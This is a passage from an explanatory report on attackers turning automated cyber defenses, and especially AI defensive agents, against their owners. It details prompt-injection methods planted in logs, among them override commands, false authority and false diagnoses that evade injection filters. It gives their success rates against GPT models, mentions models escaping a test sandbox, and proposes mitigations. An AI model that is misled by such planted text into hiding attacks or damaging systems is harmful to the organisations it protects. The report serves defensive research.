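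Another version made the defender block legitimate requests. One type of Polygraph signature scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. To calculate the score, it divides each suspicious feature's frequency in attack samples by its frequency in ordinary traffic, then multiplies the results for all the suspicious features in the request.

Suppose an uncommon but legitimate type of request has ten distinctive features, each found in 5 percent of ordinary traffic and 30 percent of the attack samples. Each feature multiplies the score by 6, so the legitimate request scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. An attack sample with only three of them gets 6³, or 216, from those features. The worm's real features would have to multiply its score by about another 280,000 for the attack to look more suspicious than the legitimate request. The formula goes wrong because it treats the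 ten features as independent evidence, although they occur together in ordinary traffic.

No threshold then separates legitimate requests from the worm. Polygraph must either block the legitimate requests or let the worm through, depending on how many false alarms its operator will tolerate. If it blocks the requests, it harms its owner by cutting off traffic the attacker chose. Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack would work under a wide range of conditions, and that collecting more samples wouldn't help. Like Chung and Mok, they favored systems that examine how an attack affects the vulnerable program. Such systems are harder to deploy because they have to run that program.

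### Making endpoint protection delete good files

Antivirus programs and EDR tools delete or quarantine files they classify as malicious. Since any file might be malware, they have permission to delete almost anything on the machine. In 2022 a researcher at the security company SafeBreach tested whether a user without administrator rights could misuse that permission.

SafeBreach (2022) reported that six of the 11 products deleted legitimate files or folders that the user had no right to delete. Some could delete system files that Windows needs to start. The products correctly judged the file they examined, but before they deleted it, the user could change what they would delete. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the maker of Avast and AVG released fixes. In the slides for the same work, *Aikido Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers*, Yair (2022) suspected that more products had the weakness but had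 not found a way to trigger it in them.

That attack required an account on the machine. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (Bar and Cohen, 2023), also from SafeBreach, showed that an outsider without an account could cause Microsoft Defender, or Kaspersky's product for Linux, to mistake a log or an entire database for malware and delete it. The attack worked because some security products recognize malware by short byte sequences, and servers store data from strangers, such as records of web requests and answers on registration forms. The security tools couldn't undo the deletion, according to Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024).

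The vendors were slow to fix the problem. Microsoft's April 2023 patch stopped attackers from deleting databases remotely but didn't block every form of the attack. Kaspersky released no patch at the time, though it said it planned improvements. Microsoft then had to fix another publicly listed flaw in its product, rated high severity in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender Denial of Service Vulnerability* (2023). At a 2024 conference, Bar and Cohen presented ways around both of Microsoft's fixes in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*.

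The 2023 attack did not work against products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning to identify malware. But SentinelOne's product was among the six that failed in 2022. More accurate malware detection doesn't help if an attacker can make the product delete a different file from the one it flagged.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a measure of reach

SafeBreach's attacks damaged one machine at a time. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which no attacker caused, spread much further.

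On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released what its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as a regular update, intended to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main fault was a mismatch in the number of inputs, which made CrowdStrike's software read memory out of bounds and crashed the Windows kernel. The update affected more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

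About 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company added the missing check on memory and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the bug to run code or gain extra privileges.

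The outage was so large because the software had deep access to each machine and every machine accepted the same update. An attacker who tricks endpoint protection into deleting a database still has to reach each server separately. But if a central service decided what to delete and sent that decision to every customer, one successful trick could spread as widely as the faulty update did.

### Did ordinary limits contain the harm?

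People who favor automated defense can reply that organizations still use most of these defenses, including lockouts, firewalls and endpoint protection, presumably because they prevent more harm than attackers cause through them. Most of the published cases are also demonstrations by researchers on their own machines, which don't show that criminals often use these methods.

This is a reasonable argument for the defenses that survived. It is weaker for automatic responses in general, because some designs were never tested in practice. Newsome and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had yet deployed automatic worm signatures widely. The lack of known attacks also doesn't prove that a defense is hard to abuse, since criminals who want money may have had more profitable things to do than cause an outage.

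The reply also relies on limits that keep the harm tolerable. How well they can do so depends on how long the harm from one action lasts and how far it spreads:

| Defense | How long the harm lasts | What one action affects |
|---|---|---|
| Account lockout | Until the lock expires or staff remove it | One account |
| Censorship equipment | Usually one to three minutes, but renewable | Access to one service |
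| Learned signatures | Until someone removes the signature | All matching requests to the network |
| Endpoint protection | Permanent without a backup | Files or a database on one machine |
| CrowdStrike's update (no attacker) | Ten days for nearly all machines to return | More than 8.5 million machines |

Time limits work fairly well for lockouts, because a vandal has to keep sending wrong passwords to keep an account locked. The censorship study shows that renewing a block can take so little effort that the limit hardly matters. A time limit doesn't help with deleted files unless the tool keeps a copy it can restore.

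Limits on how often a defender may act are most useful when each action does little damage. They can stop an attacker from getting the defender to lock 1,000 accounts in a minute, but a limit of one deletion a day still allows the defender to delete a customer database.

Exemptions had mixed results. Autograph's list failed because it exempted fragments of requests rather than whole services. A simpler restriction helped in Bar and Cohen's tests, where AVG and Avast scanned only certain types of file, so an attacker could endanger fewer files. However, malware may go undetected in the files a product ignores. That risk is often acceptable for a database, which a security tool can report to staff without deleting.

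The most convincing fixes made the defender confirm the threat before acting, as China's censors did with the VPN Gate list and Vigilante did with worms. But confirming a threat takes time and computing power, and speed is the main reason for automating the response.

### What carries over to AI agents

Chung and Mok expected the problem to spread beyond signatures. They warned that as defenses begin to change the systems they protect, attackers "may deliberately trigger the defense" to cause a change that suits them. A defensive agent makes such changes, and as with the lockout rule, its software may have no bug to patch.

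AI agents also have a gap between checking and acting, and it may be longer. The endpoint products were vulnerable to changes made between examining a file and deleting it. The agent that Gao and colleagues tested took 20 minutes to plan a recovery, and an attacker could change a great deal in that time. Unless such an agent checks again immediately before each action, it may carry out a sound decision on the wrong target.

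Malicious training is a threat only to some agents. The defenders in the CAGE challenges learned in simulators, where an outside attacker could not influence the training data. An agent that keeps learning from live traffic or from its own past incidents is exposed to the attack, as Polygraph was, because attackers produce some of the data it learns from.

Agents may also be harder to fool in some ways. A rule that looks for a few bytes can't consider that the file is a customer database that has been in use for years, but an agent that knows this could ask someone before deleting it. An attacker can also buy a product with fixed rules and test attacks against it in private until one works. An agent whose decisions depend on the whole situation is less predictable, though an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one mistake.

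But an agent's flexibility also gives an attacker more to exploit. A lockout rule reads one kind of event and can only lock accounts. An agent may read many kinds of data and choose among many actions, and if it uses a language model, the wording of the data can influence the choice. An agent is also harder to repair. Microsoft needed more than one attempt to correct how Defender handled a few bytes, even though its engineers had a definite rule to change. Developers can retrain a learned policy or a language model, or restrict what it may do, but they can't point to the line that caused the mistake and check that it is gone.

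## How AI responders are misled by the data they read

An AI responder learns about attacks from telemetry, and attackers write part of it, such as the usernames they try. This text often contains the evidence of the attack, so a language model investigating it usually has to read text the attacker chose.

Attackers forged log entries to hide their tracks long before language models existed. Checking the format of entries stops some forgeries, but it doesn't help when a correctly formatted entry contains misleading text.

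Such text can affect a responder in three ways. The model may label a real attack harmless, so nobody investigates it. It may write a report that omits or downplays the attack. Or it may accept a false explanation of a problem and choose a fix that damages the system.

A missed attack or a softened report makes an organization worse off only if the model replaced an analyst or a rule that would have done better. A harmful fix is the clearest case of new attack surface, because the damage would not have happened without the responder. Attackers can similarly trigger an account lockout on purpose, but with an AI responder they may also be able to suggest the response.

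### Missed attacks and softened reports

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as an analyst's assistant in a security operations center. They generated artificial log records, 60 percent of which showed attacks such as password guessing or attempts to send commands to a database. They then planted text in one field of each malicious record. The model had to label the record, summarize it or recommend a response, but couldn't act itself. The imagined attacker had no account and could only send traffic to public services.

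Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text:

- Override: a plain command to ignore earlier instructions.
- False authority: a claim to come from someone senior on the security team.
- Imitation: text that copies the layout and conclusions of trusted tools.
- Disguise: an instruction made to look like encoded data.

They combined these with three jobs and four ways of setting up the model, which made 48 conditions with 120 malicious records in each.

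In the basic setup, which had no protection, false authority led GPT-4o-mini to label 68 percent of the attacks harmless. Imitation did so for only 17 percent, but it succeeded in 96 percent of summaries. Overrides never changed a label in any setup, although they succeeded in up to 15 percent of summaries and 9 percent of recommendations. Disguised instructions never worked. The records containing them also held real attacks, so the model seems to have recognized these attacks reliably when the planted text did not affect it. The planted text, rather than ordinary error, therefore probably caused most of the other failures.

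The misleading summaries rarely stated that an attack was harmless. Most left it out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, a monitoring program that searched for explicit verdicts would miss nearly all of these failures. A person would also find them hard to spot, because nothing in a summary shows what is missing.

For recommendations, an attempt succeeded if the model advised against acting on a real attack. In the basic setup, imitation succeeded 39 percent of the time and false authority 34 percent.

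The model processed one record at a time, but a real intrusion usually leaves many. If an attacker had a 68 percent chance of hiding each record, and these chances were independent, the chance of hiding all ten of ten records would be 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 percent. The chances aren't independent, however, because text that works on one record will probably work on similar ones. An assistant that reads many records together might detect the attack from other records even if one is hidden, but a single planted text might also change how it describes all of them.

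### How much simple defenses help

Pandey and Bhujang compared the basic setup with three simple defenses. The first marks where each field begins and ends and tells the model that the contents are data, not instructions. The second does the same and also deletes phrases that look like injections. The third marks the fields and limits the model to a few prewritten answers.

Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three jobs, the attacks succeeded 26.6 percent of the time in the basic setup and 11.8 percent with prewritten answers, the defense with the lowest average. These averages make every setup look safer than it is, because a quarter of the attempts used disguised instructions, which never worked. A sensible attacker would use whatever works best. The last three columns of this table give the success rate of the most effective kind of text for each job:

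| Setup | Average, all attacks | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields, suspicious phrases deleted | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields, prewritten answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Against the most effective planted text, deleting phrases worked about as well as prewritten answers for summaries and recommendations, and better for labels. Differences of less than about seven to nine percentage points could be due to chance. Prewritten answers stop the model from writing misleading prose, but it still reads the planted text and may pick the wrong answer. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test phrase deletion and prewritten answers together, which might have worked better than either alone.

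An attacker who never sees the model's output may not know which text works best, but could send several kinds. Even with the better defenses, the most effective text made more than a third of summaries misleading. Suppose analysts check one summary in ten against the original record and catch every error in the ones they check. With prewritten answers, about 34 percent of the attacks (0.38 × 0.9) would still get past them. Occasional checks help analysts discover that someone is planting text, but do little to protect any particular summary.

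Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless", and that a person review summaries before anyone dismisses a serious alert. They also advise against letting a model recommend inaction unless software can check the supporting evidence.

### When an agent accepts a false diagnosis

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful fixes by operations agents, which work out why a service is failing and how to repair it. These agents look for faults rather than intruders, but like defensive agents, they read telemetry and can change the system. Some organizations let the agent carry out the repair, while others have an engineer do it on the agent's advice.

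The attacker in the study can use only the target's public website or programming interface and knows nothing about the agent. The planted text contains a plausible but false explanation of a fault, along with a repair that would make the system less secure, but it doesn't order the agent to do anything.

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three applications built for research: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. The attacker wanted the agent to install software from an untrusted source, go back to an older version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90 percent of the 180 runs.

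| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, untrusted source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

Going back to an older version probably worked best because engineers often do that when something breaks. The hotel service was the hardest target because outsiders could influence only its records of requested web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the text. In the shop, the attack left only five or six altered entries per 100 requests, yet it succeeded 92 percent of the time. One such entry may be enough to mislead an agent that searches the logs for the cause of a fault.

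Pasquini and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, so the figures measure bad decisions, not completed break-ins. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

An engineer who had to approve the repair might reject it. But the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding correct details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the software in use, and an engineer who checked those details would find them accurate. The study didn't test how often engineers would approve the repairs, so it doesn't show how much protection requiring their approval gives.

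In the main tests, a surge of errors activated the agent, and an outsider can cause one. Pasquini and colleagues also tested agents that inspected the system on a schedule, using the combination of agent design and model that had been hardest to fool. The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. A schedule stops the attacker from choosing when the agent acts, but the agent still reads what the attacker wrote.

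### Why injection filters missed the attack

Pasquini and colleagues tested their planted text on three filters meant to catch prompt injection before a model reads it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of it, and DataSentinel, an academic filter, caught 15 percent. None of the three flagged harmless text by mistake, so their operators would have seen no sign of a problem.

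The researchers think the filters failed because a false diagnosis offers what looks like a quick way to complete the model's task, whereas typical prompt injections are meant to replace that task with another one.

Ordinary injections did much worse. The researchers tried ten well-known ones on the social network with GPT-4o, the easiest target, with the model's extra safeguards turned off, and none succeeded. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognized an attempted attack on the application and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the planted text.

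This fits the finding by Pandey and Bhujang that overrides never changed a label. Both studies suggest that models have become fairly good at refusing orders they find in data but are still easy to mislead with false information. That difference may be hard to remove, because an agent can refuse every order in a log and still do its job, but it has to rely on some of the log's information to make a diagnosis. A company that tests its responder only with well-known override commands will therefore greatly overestimate the responder's safety.

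### Replacing everything outsiders write

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defense called AIOpsShield, which replaces all text that outsiders are known to be able to write, without trying to judge whether it is malicious.

Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through the application's inputs and checks where it appears in the telemetry. It then uses a language model to help create a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield uses the templates to find text from outsiders and replaces it with neutral labels, such as a numbered username. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. Staff can read the original entries.

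The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

An agent with AIOpsShield repaired ordinary faults in 17 of 36 runs, compared with 18 without it. This is encouraging, but the test was small. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, and the agent never solved five of the tasks with or without AIOpsShield, so only the other seven could have revealed a decline.

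AIOpsShield protects only the entries its setup covers. An attacker's text could still reach the agent through an input the setup missed or a log entry too irregular to match a template. The researchers recommend that people check the templates, since the language model that helps write them can make mistakes. An application update could also create new kinds of entries, so the organization would need to repeat the setup. AIOpsShield also can't help if an attacker has tampered with the agent's tools or with other material the agent reads.

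A bigger problem for defensive agents is that AIOpsShield relies on the agent having little use for text written by outsiders. In security work that text is often the evidence, though an agent looking for a wrong setting may not need it. If a visitor types a database command into a shop's search box, an agent that sees only a neutral label in place of the command can't tell the attack from an ordinary search. A conventional detector could read the original text and pass only its verdict to the agent. This would keep the attacker's wording away from the model, but an attacker could still set off the detector on purpose.

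Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in security operations centers, but they did not test the attack or AIOpsShield on one. Pandey and Bhujang tested security tasks, but with a model that could not act. So neither study measures how often an outsider could make a defensive agent damage its own network. Still, the high success rates in both suggest that the risk is serious wherever an agent reads raw telemetry and can make changes.

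### False events and learned defenders

Replacing an attacker's text doesn't remove the events the attacker causes. An outsider can still produce failed logins, strange connections and floods of errors, and an agent will still see how many there were and when they happened.

False events matter most for defenders trained by reinforcement learning. These defenders usually receive events as numbers or categories, so wording doesn't affect them, but a false event can still cause them to act. Pasquini and colleagues describe two earlier studies. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham et al., 2021) showed that an attacker could influence a learned defender by tampering with its telemetry. *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* (Burbano et al., 2025) studied an attacker who alters or invents logs and alerts to steer a learned defender's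 actions.

Both studies assume that the attacker already has extensive privileges on part of the system. Such an attacker can do a lot of harm without the defender's help, so these results are less alarming than an attack by an outsider with no access. But an intruder who controls one machine may not be able to reach the others, while the defender can. If false alerts from that machine make the defender shut down a healthy server elsewhere, the intruder has caused damage that would have been impossible without the defender, which meets the test for new attack surface.

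More than half of KEEP's restores in CAGE 4 were unnecessary even though nobody was trying to mislead it, which gives some idea of how easily a responder could be misled. An intruder who could add false events might cause even more unnecessary restores, but the contest didn't include such an intruder.

To steer a learned defender, an attacker has to produce a pattern of events that leads to the action they want, which is difficult without knowing how the defender reacts. With a language model, the attacker can describe the action and give a reason for it. Language models are therefore probably easier for an outsider to steer, though neither of the newer studies compared the two.

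### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in both newer studies are old. Pasquini and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and GPT-4o-mini in July 2024. An organization installing a defensive agent in late 2026 can choose a much more capable model, so these success rates are a poor estimate of how often the same attacks would work today.

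These attacks may work less often as models improve. GPT-4.1 fell for the false diagnosis less often than GPT-4o, and Pasquini and colleagues think this is because more advanced models are more likely to notice that an altered log entry is malformed or contains advice that doesn't belong there. But their better agent design, running on GPT-4.1, still chose the attacker's repair 82 percent of the time.

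Pandey and Bhujang illustrate how quickly such results go out of date. Besides testing GPT-4o-mini, they wrote a simple program that imitated a model, with success rates based on earlier research. The program predicted that overrides would hide 92 percent of attacks from an unprotected classifier, but with GPT-4o-mini the figure was zero. It was about right for imitation in unprotected summaries, predicting 95 percent against an actual 96. Models had become resistant to the best-known attack but not to the less familiar one, and newer models may repeat that pattern with false diagnoses.

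Attackers might succeed considerably more often if they revised the text after seeing how the model responded, which neither study tested. They can also keep trying, and a small chance of success on each attempt adds up, as with the randomized classifiers that Lucas and colleagues studied. Failed attempts carry some risk for the attacker, because the agent may recognize them and alert staff, as GPT-4o did with many of the ordinary injections. So a newer model with a low failure rate would be safe only if it also reported most of the attempts it resisted and someone acted on those reports.

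The most informative test would give a 2026 model a security job and the power to act, then let attackers revise their text after each failure. It should also count how often the model raises the alarm.

### Was the AI tool in the Binance theft a defender?

All the success rates above come from laboratory systems, so they don't show how often criminals mislead AI responders in practice. The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of the company's own AI tools, so that theft might seem to be a real case.

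Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, said that a compromised engineer's laptop may have given the attacker access, but didn't mention an AI tool. A longer report on November 3 did, and Constantin (2026) recounts its sequence of events in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June the attackers infected the computer of an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already identified the engineer's colleagues. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They carried out the theft nine days later with stolen credentials.

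AI also had a part in the June infection, which is easy to confuse with the later hijacking but did not require anyone to mislead an AI model. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program.

Constantin describes the internal tool as something the attackers used to reach the developers' systems and doesn't say that it watched for or responded to attacks, so it doesn't appear to have been a defender. There is also no sign that planted text misled it. The attackers were working from an employee's computer, so the tool may have treated their requests as the employee's. The theft therefore isn't evidence that criminals have turned an AI defender against its owner, though a fuller description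 of the tool could change that.

The case is still a warning about tools with wide access. The internal tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two others. A defensive agent often needs similar access to isolate machines and revoke credentials, and it would be at least as useful to an intruder who could give it orders. Cleaning the telemetry wouldn't prevent this misuse, but a closed list of permitted actions could limit the damage whether the intruder gives the agent orders or misleads it.

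The theft also shows why companies want automated responses. The attackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to freeze withdrawals, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). An agent that stopped withdrawals in the first few minutes might have saved much of the money. But if outsiders could mislead that agent with a few false log entries, they could stop withdrawals for every customer even when no theft was happening.

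## Limiting which actions a defensive agent can take

Better filters and newer models may reduce how often planted text misleads a defensive agent, but nobody has found a way to prevent it entirely. The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model and to limit what a deceived model can do. David C argues for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is the attack on the online shop's search box, and programmers can prevent it completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model allows no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has more privileges than the attacker, who may always be able to trick it into misusing them.

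David C therefore recommends using ordinary software, not another model, to restrict what the system can do. These restrictions also help when the model makes a mistake that no attacker caused. An organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

### A closed list of actions

An agent that writes its own commands can do anything its account permits. An agent restricted to a fixed list of actions, such as "block an address" and "isolate a machine", can't be tricked into deleting a database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the action-selector pattern and compares the model to a switch that turns a request into one of several predefined actions. The list limits what the agent can do to the system, whereas AIOpsShield limits what it reads and prewritten answers limit what it writes.

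*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the guarantee as a theorem. An agent has a finite set of action types, and a function takes each requested action, its parameters and its context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the function always gives the same answer to the same request, contains no language model and examines every action, then no output from the model can cause an action that is outside the set or that the function denies. This is almost true by definition, but the conditions are useful to engineers because a single tool that bypasses the function breaks the guarantee. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the allowed actions are harmless.

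The software that enforces a boundary can also have flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards, and the models were trying to complete a hacking task. A defensive agent that can only pick actions from a list has far fewer ways to exploit such a flaw, but its operators still have to secure the software that checks its choices.

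### From a fixed intent to a command

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender whose language model reads a summary of related alerts and chooses from a closed list of six "intents": block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script from a template. The model also supplies an argument, such as the address to block. A central program inserts the argument into a prewritten command for Windows, Linux or macOS, so the model never writes commands.

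Before sending a command, the central program checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. It also checks that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no special characters that could change its meaning.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the design against three simulated attacks, which produced 54 alerts. The model proposed 41 actions, typically within a minute of the alert. The system carried out none of them because the researchers had set it to wait for manual approval.

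- **Password guessing.** All 36 proposals were to block the attacker's address, which was correct.
- **A malicious program.** The model proposed killing a process, also correctly, but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. According to the researchers, the argument check would have rejected this.
- **A stolen account.** The model never proposed disabling the account. It proposed blocking the attacker's address four times instead.

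Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained. But the four proposals in the last case were valid, and blocking one address would leave the stolen account usable from any other address. The limits kept the mistake from doing much damage, but they didn't make the response effective.

Checking only the form of an argument also leaves a bigger gap, because the software can confirm that an argument is an internet address but not that the address belongs to the attacker. If planted text led the model to block a customer, that action could pass every check. The list also includes deleting files, which did the most lasting damage when SafeBreach's researchers misled endpoint protection.

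### PocketAgents

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes defensive agents that acted during simulated attacks, each limited to a fixed list of actions. Each agent consists of three files: a manifest, a prompt and a context file. The manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and how much telemetry it may retrieve, so a reviewer can read it to see what the agent is allowed to do. The prompt contains instructions for investigating, and the context file describes the local network, including which services normally send monitoring data.

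The agent investigates with read-only queries and then submits a report. The software carries out the requested action only if the report has the right format and the action is on the manifest. The design also calls for checking that the target appears in the telemetry the agent retrieved, which would catch an invented address. In these trials, the researchers ran that check only afterwards.

They used an emulated company network and an attack modeled on DarkSide, the ransomware campaign that hit the US company Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and another looked for data leaving the network. Both could request only one action, a block on network traffic to a particular address and port. The researchers planned 36 trials with six models, but the model providers rejected the requests to three of them for technical reasons. These are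 the results of the other 18 trials:

| Model | Attack blocked | Report failed format check | Valid report, no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 trials with a block, the attack got no further than the first machine and the attacker stole nothing. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In each of the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. Four of those failures happened because the model's final message didn't contain a report in the required format. In the fifth, GPT-4o-mini reported in the correct format that it had not confirmed any malware. Barbieri and colleagues class this as a valid decision, even though the model missed the attack.

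One trial shows the value of a narrow action. A web server was sending ordinary monitoring data and the malware's messages to the same outside address through different ports. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, blocked only the port the malware used. Blocking the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

All 13 blocks targeted the attacker's server, but the trials hardly tested the closed list. No agent requested an action outside its manifest, so the software never had to refuse one. The researchers planted no misleading text and ran no trials without an attack, so the results don't show how often an agent would block a legitimate service. They also didn't compare these agents with one whose output was unrestricted.

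### Protected systems and bad moments

An agent also needs limits on where and when it may act. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which defines the conditions in which a car may drive itself. They define an agent's authority as a set of permitted combinations of four things:

authority ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses

In one example, the agent is allowed to isolate a machine that no live service depends on, but it needs approval to act on a customer-facing service. It is never allowed to revoke credentials across the whole organization, and during maintenance it can only give advice.

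Kang and colleagues use two invented scenarios to explain why agents need these limits. In the first, an approved data transfer renames many files on an important server. The agent mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which interrupts a service that customers use. Isolation would have been reasonable in other circumstances, but the agent's rules didn't mention the transfer. In the second, a clock drifts during maintenance and valid login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks everyone out. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to lock everyone out and leave it milder ones, such as slowing down login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity.

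A list of protected systems can miss one that others depend on. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that first tries each containment action on a simulated copy of the network. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find each other by name. The simulation can only catch problems that the copy reproduces. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) that an action that passes a check may still be wrong if the evidence is out of date or the check is incomplete.

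If the agent is not allowed to isolate the main database server, it should have another way to deal with an intruder there, such as blocking a single suspicious connection.

### What a cap is worth

An example with invented figures shows why a defender needs a cap on how often it may act. Suppose that isolating a server costs a company $50,000 in lost business and, if the alert is true, averts a loss of $1 million. If p is the probability that the alert is true, isolating the server pays when

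p × $1,000,000 > $50,000

or when p is more than 5 percent. The company should therefore act even on alerts that are probably false. That policy works well if false alarms are accidents, but it also means that an attacker doesn't need a very convincing forgery.

If an attacker can produce false alerts, the company pays $50,000 each time the agent acts on one. Acting on twenty in one day would cost $1 million, as much as the attack the agent is supposed to prevent. The false alerts also make every alert less trustworthy. With 40 false alerts for every true one, only about 2.4 percent of alerts are true, and acting on all of them loses money.

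A cap of three isolations a day limits the cost to $150,000 a day, no matter how many alerts the attacker forges and even if the model classifies them all as real.

But an attacker who knows about the cap can use it up with three false alerts and then launch the real attack. The company would then pay $150,000 for the false alarms and lose $1 million, whereas without a cap it would isolate four servers for $200,000 and avert the loss. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger an urgent alarm, and the agent should still be able to take actions that cost less. Separate caps for different sources of alerts would also make it harder for an attacker who can forge alerts from one source to block all further isolations. The system that Koutidis and colleagues built limits the number of actions in each cycle and makes each rule wait before acting on the same target again.

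Operators should also cap how many machines or users the agent can affect, because the agent in Kang and colleagues' lockout scenario revoked every user's credentials with a single decision.

### Automatic expiry and tested reversal

A time limit reduces the cost of each mistake. If the $50,000 in the example comes from ten hours offline at $5,000 an hour, an isolation that ends after two hours costs $10,000, and the worst day under the cap costs $30,000. A real intruder could regain access when the isolation ends, so someone has to be able to investigate within those two hours. PocketAgents doesn't yet support blocks that expire.

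Expiry works only for actions that someone can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are approved in advance, narrow and reversible. When *SENTINEL-RL*'s agent acts on its own, it may take only reversible actions and must write a script to undo each one. A model that has misunderstood the situation might also write a bad script, so preparing and testing the reversal beforehand would be safer. Kang and colleagues want staff to rehearse reversals and to suspend the agent's authority if a rehearsal fails or takes too long.

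Some actions are harder to undo than they appear. Restoring a machine from a clean copy gets it working again but may erase evidence an investigator needs. *SOCpilot* (2026) gives restoring a machine before it has been investigated as an example of a recommendation that can break an organization's rules. The agent may need a rule about the order of its actions as well as a list of the actions it can take.

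### Separate credentials and a protected log

A closed list gives little protection if the agent's account allows much more than the list does, because anyone who stole the account's credentials could ignore the list. The account should therefore have only the permissions that the listed actions require. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, warns against credentials that never change or that several agents share. If each agent has its own credentials, staff can shut out one agent without stopping the rest and can tell which agent took an action. The guidance also warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts, because the agent may keep using a permission that should have ended.

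David C mentions a stricter rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A defensive agent can't follow this rule completely, because it reads text from strangers who have no privileges. One compromise is to let a model without privileges read the raw logs and pass only a few fixed fields to the component that acts, much as a conventional detector could pass on only its verdict.

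The agent should also be unable to change the record of what it has done. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs updates and can write to files throughout a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, recommends keeping logs on another machine, where entries can be added but not changed. Kang and colleagues suggest sending important records over a one-way connection. The log should include refused requests too, since attackers usually need several tries to succeed, and David C notes that failed requests could reveal an attack early.

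### What tight limits cost

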